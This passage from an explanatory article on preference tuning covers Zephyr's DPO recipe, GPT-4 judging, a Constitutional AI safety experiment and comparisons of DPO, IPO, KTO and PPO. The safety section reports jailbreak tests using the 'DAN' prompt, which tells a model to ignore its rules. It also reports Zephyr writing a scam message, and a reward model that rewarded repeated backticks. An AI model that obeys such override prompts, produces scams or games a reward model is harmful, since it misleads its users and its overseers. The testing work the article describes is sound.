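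More SFT on the best-rated answers from the same dataset made the model worse on both tests, so it was no substitute for DPO. This suggests that the comparison with a rejected answer matters, not just the presence of a good one.

Tunstall and colleagues described DPO's gain over SFT as large on both benchmarks. That is fair for MT-Bench, but a single pass of DPO had no detectable effect on AlpacaEval, where the gain was 0.4 points and each score had a standard error of about 1.2. The final model, trained with three passes, scored higher on AlpacaEval, at 90.6%.

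H4 got its best scores from three passes of DPO after one of SFT, which is surprising because the model had already overfitted after the first DPO pass. By then it ranked nearly every training pair correctly, which normally means that a model has begun to memorize its data and that further training will hurt. When the model had more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training did make it worse.

Lambert, who co-wrote the Zephyr paper, is cautious about this result. He notes in Interconnects that MT-Bench differences of the size H4 saw between these versions are often considered noise, and that labs commonly just take the highest score. The finding that overfitting did no visible harm is therefore better supported than the choice of three passes. Lambert saw a similar pattern in Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that he and colleagues trained at the Allen Institute for AI. Its AlpacaEval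 score rose by 5 points in the first pass of DPO, 4 in the second and very little in the third.

### Low learning rates

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, more than four months before Zephyr, and found that it needed almost no tuning, but other groups struggled to get good chat models out of it. Lambert's explanation is that their learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, were too high. H4 used a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, 40 times lower than its own rate for SFT and 600 times lower than the 3 × 10⁻⁴ that Lambert calls the usual default. Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, credits Zephyr with discovering these "weird low learning rates" and says they have since become standard.

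DPO may need a small learning rate because its loss rewards only a wider gap between the log-probabilities of two answers, not fluent text. A large update can widen that gap by damaging the model's ability to write either answer, while small updates preserve more of what the model learned in SFT. LoRA training can use a higher learning rate, and Hugging Face's documentation recommends about 10⁻⁵.

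Zephyr had a better base model and new data as well as a different learning rate, and H4's published comparisons vary the stages and the number of passes but not the learning rate. Lambert suspects that something about UltraFeedback helped. The best evidence for the recipe as a whole is that the Tülu 2 team copied Zephyr's DPO settings to a Llama 2 model ten times as large, and their first full run at that size succeeded, with an MT-Bench score of 7.89. Both models used UltraFeedback, so this doesn't show that the settings suit other data.

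H4 later trained Zephyr 7B Gemma from Google's Gemma 7B, using the same sequence of SFT and DPO. For Zephyr 141B, based on the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, H4 replaced DPO with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Lambert explains that ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model.

### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

GPT-4 rated the answers in Zephyr's preference data and also graded the model on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. DPO trained Zephyr towards the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly, so higher grades from GPT-4 may partly reflect that training rather than better answers. Interconnects calls this a hard-to-measure form of contamination. H4 named GPT-4 evaluation as the study's main limitation, because GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its own output and long answers that may be wrong. The overlap also affects the comparison of training stages, since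 only the versions trained on UltraFeedback had learned from GPT-4's ratings.

Rafailov and colleagues had checked GPT-4 against people in their summarization experiment. On comparisons between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 67% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (65%). But the winner depended on how the researchers worded GPT-4's instructions. People preferred the DPO summary in 58% of cases. GPT-4 preferred it in 54% when asked to consider conciseness, but in only 47% when simply asked which summary was better. The check is also limited evidence about Zephyr, because the models in it had learned from human preferences and not from GPT-4's.

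Some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so it isn't fair to compare Zephyr's score of 57.4% on that test with Llama 2 Chat 70B's 44.9%. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, also found that some bad answers in the dataset had high overall scores. It rebuilt the preference pairs using GPT-4's ratings on the separate criteria, then trained its own version of Zephyr on them, called Notus.

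### Safety and the Constitutional AI recipe

H4 trained Zephyr to be helpful and did not consider safety. When the team asked the finished model for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. Lambert found that Zephyr was the clearest outlier among comparable models on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, and linked this to the filtering of UltraChat. When H4 removed unhelpful replies, it probably removed refusals too.

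Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, published in February 2024, adapts a method from Anthropic in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. The researchers had Mistral 7B Instruct answer prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for ways to steal a phone from a shop. They then asked the model to criticize each answer under one of the principles and revise it. The revision became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one, so neither people nor GPT-4 had to label anything.

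The model sometimes failed to identify answers that broke a principle, and its revisions often began with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response". The team added worked examples to the instructions to address both problems. They split about 42,600 prompts equally between SFT and DPO and mixed the new data with UltraChat and UltraFeedback.

To test safety, they used ten harmful prompts that were not in the training data, with and without a system prompt telling the model to behave safely. They also tried a "DAN" prompt, a well-known text that tells a model to ignore its rules. The table shows on how many of the ten prompts each model avoided harmful content.

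| Model | Plain prompt | Safety prompt | DAN | Safety prompt and DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constitutional data, SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Constitutional data, SFT only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional data, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

The new data clearly helped, and the safety prompt did nothing for the model trained without that data. Hugging Face described the constitutional models as strongly resistant even to DAN, which is generous given that DAN worked on half the prompts. The test also used only ten prompts, and a model that fails on a quarter of such requests would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. DPO did not improve on SFT in these counts, so the gains seem to have come from the revised answers rather than from the comparison between answers.

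Training for safety did not visibly reduce helpfulness. Adding 15% of the constitutional data raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, probably because the revised answers came from a fairly strong chat model, as the team noted. The DPO models' scores varied more but did not drop significantly.

The team also rewrote two of the principles to ask for sarcastic refusals in the style of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. With that data, DPO did seem to help against DAN, giving 9 safe answers out of 10 compared with 7 for SFT alone. Hugging Face still recommended the SFT version because further testing showed that the DPO model was over-trained and too snarky.

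## Choosing a method and its settings: DPO, IPO, KTO and PPO

By the time Zephyr showed that DPO could produce a good chat model, researchers were already proposing replacements. In January 2024, in the last post of the series, Hugging Face staff compared DPO with two of them, IPO and KTO. IPO addresses DPO's tendency to overfit preferences that look certain, and KTO removes the need for paired responses. Both keep the reference model and a setting named beta, but beta has a different effect in each method, which makes a fair comparison harder.

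### IPO and near-certain preferences

The Bradley-Terry formula can also convert the share of annotators who prefer an answer into a difference in scores. If 60% of annotators prefer the chosen answer, the difference is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If 99% prefer it, the difference is about 4.6, and if everyone does, no finite difference is large enough. Most preference datasets contain each pair once, with a single label, so the observed share is nearly always 100%.

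DPO has the same problem. Its loss keeps falling as h, the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, grows. With enough training, a model could therefore cut the probability of a rejected answer to almost nothing because of a single label. Raising beta slows this down but puts no limit on h. In practice, low learning rates and short runs stop DPO long before that happens.

IPO sets a limit in the loss itself:

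loss = (h − 1 / (2 × beta))²

With a beta of 0.1, IPO's target for the gap h is 5. Its loss is 4 at a gap of 3, 0 at a gap of 5 and 225 at a gap of 20, so training reduces that last gap toward 5. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.55 at 3 to 0.13 at 20, so training still pushes the gap wider.

The difference is clearest when several annotators label the same pair. The table gives the gap at which each loss is lowest, again with a beta of 0.1.

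| Annotators who prefer the chosen answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

DPO's best gap depends on the logarithm of the odds, which grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. IPO's best gap depends on the percentage of agreement itself. The "identity" in its name refers to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

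The drawback of IPO's fixed target is that, when each pair has one label, it pushes every pair towards the same gap, whether the chosen answer is far better or barely better. DPO also has no information about the size of the difference, but it lets the gap vary from pair to pair.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) also limits the gap, by assuming that some share of the labels is wrong. If the user sets that share to 10%, the loss is lowest at a gap of 22, as in the 90% row of the table. TRL's developers added IPO, KTO and cDPO to the DPO trainer in version 0.7.5, according to the notes in PyUp's *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*.

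### KTO and single ratings

Suppose a company's chatbot has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Users will rate thousands of answers, but hardly any two of those answers will respond to the same prompt. DPO and IPO can't use such data. KTO can, because its loss looks at one answer at a time:

loss for a good answer = 1 − sigmoid(beta × (log ratio − KL))

loss for a bad answer = 1 − sigmoid(beta × (KL − log ratio))

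The log ratio is the same as in DPO, and KL is the average distance between the model and the reference model. If KL is 5, beta is 0.1 and an answer's log ratio is 10, the loss is about 0.38 if the answer is good and 0.62 if it is bad. Training therefore raises the log ratios of good answers relative to KL and lowers those of bad answers.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and care less about each further step away from it. In KTO, KL is the reference point, and the sigmoid flattens on both sides of it. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The simple formula above leaves this out, because it treats good and bad answers alike.

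DPO pushes hardest on the model's worst mistakes. Because of the flattening, KTO almost ignores an answer labeled good if the model rates it far below the reference point. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model is slow to learn from one of its worst mistakes.

### The comparison and its 60 runs

Hugging Face published the set-up in the Alignment Handbook. The README, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, describes two combinations of model and data. One is Zephyr's SFT model with UltraFeedback. The other is OpenHermes-2.5, a chat model from an independent developer, with preference pairs based on the OpenOrca dataset. For each combination, the script runs DPO, IPO and KTO with ten values of beta (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1), for a total of 60 runs at the same learning rate.

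Searching over beta for every method is much better than comparing defaults, but the experiment still has limits. Both starting models derive from Mistral 7B, so we can infer little about other model families. A shared learning rate may suit one loss better than another. The script runs each setting once, and MT-Bench scores are noisy. If ten settings were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance. A small lead for one method's best run is therefore weak evidence that the method is better.

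Another limitation is that the KTO runs do not test KTO on single ratings, which are the main reason to choose it. The script uses a loss called "kto_pair", which takes a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, so the runs only test KTO's loss on data that DPO could also use. The paired version is no longer among the losses in TRL's DPO trainer, and KTO now has its own trainer.

Outsiders can repeat the experiment. Hugging Face's collection *comparing dpo with ipo and kto* contains the datasets and some of the models, and the team offered to release the others on request.

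### The IPO correction

The comparison also exposed a mistake in TRL. DPO uses the log-probability of an answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. TRL's first version of IPO used the same sum, but the IPO loss should use the average per token, as Hugging Face later explained in the library's documentation. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* warned readers of a discrepancy and directed anyone who wanted IPO to TRL's development version.

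For example, suppose both answers in a pair are 500 tokens long. Training raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.005 and lowers that of each rejected token by the same amount, so every token becomes about half a percent more or less likely. The summed gap is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, which is IPO's target when beta is 0.1, so training on this pair stops when the model has hardly changed. If the gap is averaged over tokens instead, it is only 0.01, and the loss is still about 24.9.

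The faulty version was also inconsistent, holding the model very close to the reference model on long answers and much more loosely on short ones. For two answers of ten tokens each, the summed gap reaches 5 only when each token's log-probability has moved by 0.25, which is fifty times as far.

On MT-Bench, IPO reportedly came last before a one-line code correction and about level with DPO after it, with both ahead of paired KTO.

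Averaging also changes the scale of beta, which creates another problem. To reach an averaged gap of 5, the model could make every chosen token about twelve times as likely and every rejected token about a twelfth as likely. A short run with a low learning rate will not get near that. Even a beta of 0.9 gives a target of 0.56, which would take shifts of about 30% in each token's probability. So in most of the range Hugging Face searched, the target was probably too high to restrain the model, and the limit that distinguishes IPO from DPO may have had little effect on the corrected IPO's results.

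DPO can also average over tokens. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) searched betas from 0.01 to 0.5 for ordinary DPO and from 1.0 to 3.5 for the averaged version. The averaged version scored only 0.3% higher, but its answers were 16% shorter. SimPO, a method that averages and also drops the reference model, scored 2.7% higher with answers 23% shorter. Getting the same score with shorter answers is useful for anyone training on votes or GPT-4 ratings, both of which may favour long answers. TRL's DPO trainer now offers averaging under the name "sigmoid_norm".

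### Choosing beta

Beta is usually described as controlling how closely the model stays to the reference model. In DPO it also affects how much the model learns from each pair, because each pair's update has a weight of sigmoid(−beta × h). Suppose the model ranks one pair correctly, with a gap h of 10, and another wrongly, with a gap of −10. With a beta of 0.01, their weights are almost equal, at 0.475 and 0.525. With a beta of 0.9, the first has a weight of about 0.0001 and the second of nearly 1. A high beta therefore makes DPO concentrate on pairs the model ranks wrongly, including those that only seem wrong because they are mislabeled.

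Hugging Face's recommended range for beta widened with experience. An earlier version of its documentation described beta as typically between 0.1 and 0.5. According to the README for the 60 runs, the search includes 0.01 because the team had found it could be effective in certain configurations. Tunstall and Beeching's later slides, *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, recommend testing values from 0.01 to 1.0.

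The spacing of the beta values matters too. Half of Hugging Face's ten values lie between 0.5 and 0.9, where neighbouring values are proportionally close, and none lies between 0.01 and 0.1, a tenfold range. Someone with enough compute for only four runs would learn more from 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. These values are for DPO with summed log-probabilities and don't apply to IPO or averaged DPO.

Tunstall and Beeching observe that LoRA by itself seems to restrain the model more than training all the weights does, so the best beta for one may not suit the other. They also warn that the best SFT model does not necessarily give the best model after DPO. It is therefore worth keeping several SFT checkpoints and choosing between them after preference tuning.

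### Later tests of DPO, IPO and KTO

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) repeated half of Hugging Face's comparison on a wider set of 13 benchmarks, including MT-Bench. They started from the same kind of model, Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, and trained it on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and contrastive preference optimization (CPO). CPO drops the reference model and adds an SFT loss on the chosen answers.

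KTO scored highest on MT-Bench and every other benchmark except MMLU, and did particularly well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This ranking contradicts Hugging Face's corrected comparison, even though the starting model and data were nearly the same. Most likely, the three methods perform so similarly that training settings and noise determine the order.

The MMLU scores support that reading. They also show a small loss of knowledge after preference tuning.

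| Starting point | No preference tuning | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 60.92 | 59.88 | 59.87 | 59.53 | 59.14 |
| Mistral 7B without SFT | – | 63.14 | 62.44 | 62.31 | 62.61 |

After SFT, the four methods score within 0.8 points of one another, and all score below the SFT model. Whether the model went through SFT changed the score by about three points, far more than the choice of method did.

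SFT is still useful before DPO or IPO. Both did poorly on MT-Bench without it, as DPO had in H4's own test. KTO and CPO did about as well without SFT as with it. CPO's result is easy to explain, since its loss includes SFT on the chosen answers. KTO directly raises the probability of each good answer, while DPO can succeed just by lowering the probability of the rejected one. This may be how KTO teaches the model to hold a conversation.

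Saeidi and colleagues also found that every method did best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 training pairs, out of about 63,000 available. This may be the most useful finding for a small group, because a first experiment can use little data. Their truthfulness results deserve more caution, because TruthfulQA, the benchmark they used, overlaps with UltraFeedback.

### PPO against DPO

In the original DPO experiments, DPO did slightly better than PPO at summarising Reddit posts, but later evidence mostly favours PPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists two problems found in later research. DPO can favour answers unlike any in its training data, and DPO on a fixed dataset does worse in experiments than methods that generate new answers during training. PPO still did better in tests that gave both methods the same starting model and preference data,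 though its lead was small and the quality of the preferences also mattered a great deal.

DPO can shift probability from rejected answers to text outside its dataset, which nobody has rated. Under PPO, the model would sooner or later write such text, and the reward model would score it. This corrects the problem only as well as the reward model can judge the text, and StackLLaMA's reward model gave high scores to repeated backticks.

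Despite its advantage, PPO needs more memory than DPO. According to Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF*, it normally keeps four models in memory: the one in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts the reward. At two bytes per weight, four 7B models take 56 GB, excluding optimizer state, compared with 28 GB for DPO's two. A weak PPO result may also come from an implementation mistake, which is a reason to be wary of early comparisons that DPO won.

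Two methods fall between these extremes. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the subject of the same post, removes the value model. It has the language model write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Iterative DPO keeps DPO's simple loss but trains on new data each round. The current model writes answers, a reward model or a judge ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

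Despite PPO's lead, developers of large models still used DPO or one of its variants. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the examples. These teams could afford PPO, so cost alone doesn't explain the choice.

### Matching the method to the data

The choice of method depends largely on the form of the data. A team with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should start with KTO, because converting the ratings into pairs would discard most of them. A team with pairs should generally start with DPO, which has the longest track record and the most published settings. Neither Hugging Face's comparison nor the one by Saeidi and colleagues gives a dependable reason to prefer IPO or KTO on paired data. If many of the labels are doubtful, the team can use cDPO, a small modification of DPO. IPO is worth trying when DPO visibly overfits, provided the user searches a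 range of betas suited to averaged log-probabilities.

PPO and RLOO make sense for a team that has a good reward model, enough memory and time for failed runs. A team that is short of any of these can use iterative DPO, which offers some of the benefit of training on fresh answers and lets the team stop after any round.

When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, GRPO can train on the results directly, which is simpler than going through preference pairs. Suppose a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so training requires problems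 the model can sometimes solve.

Even beta is optional here. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for GSPO, a variant of GRPO, sets it to 0, which removes the KL penalty. The penalty is less necessary because a correct sum is still correct when the model has moved far from the reference model. With a reward model, setting beta to 0 would remove the usual safeguard against exploits.
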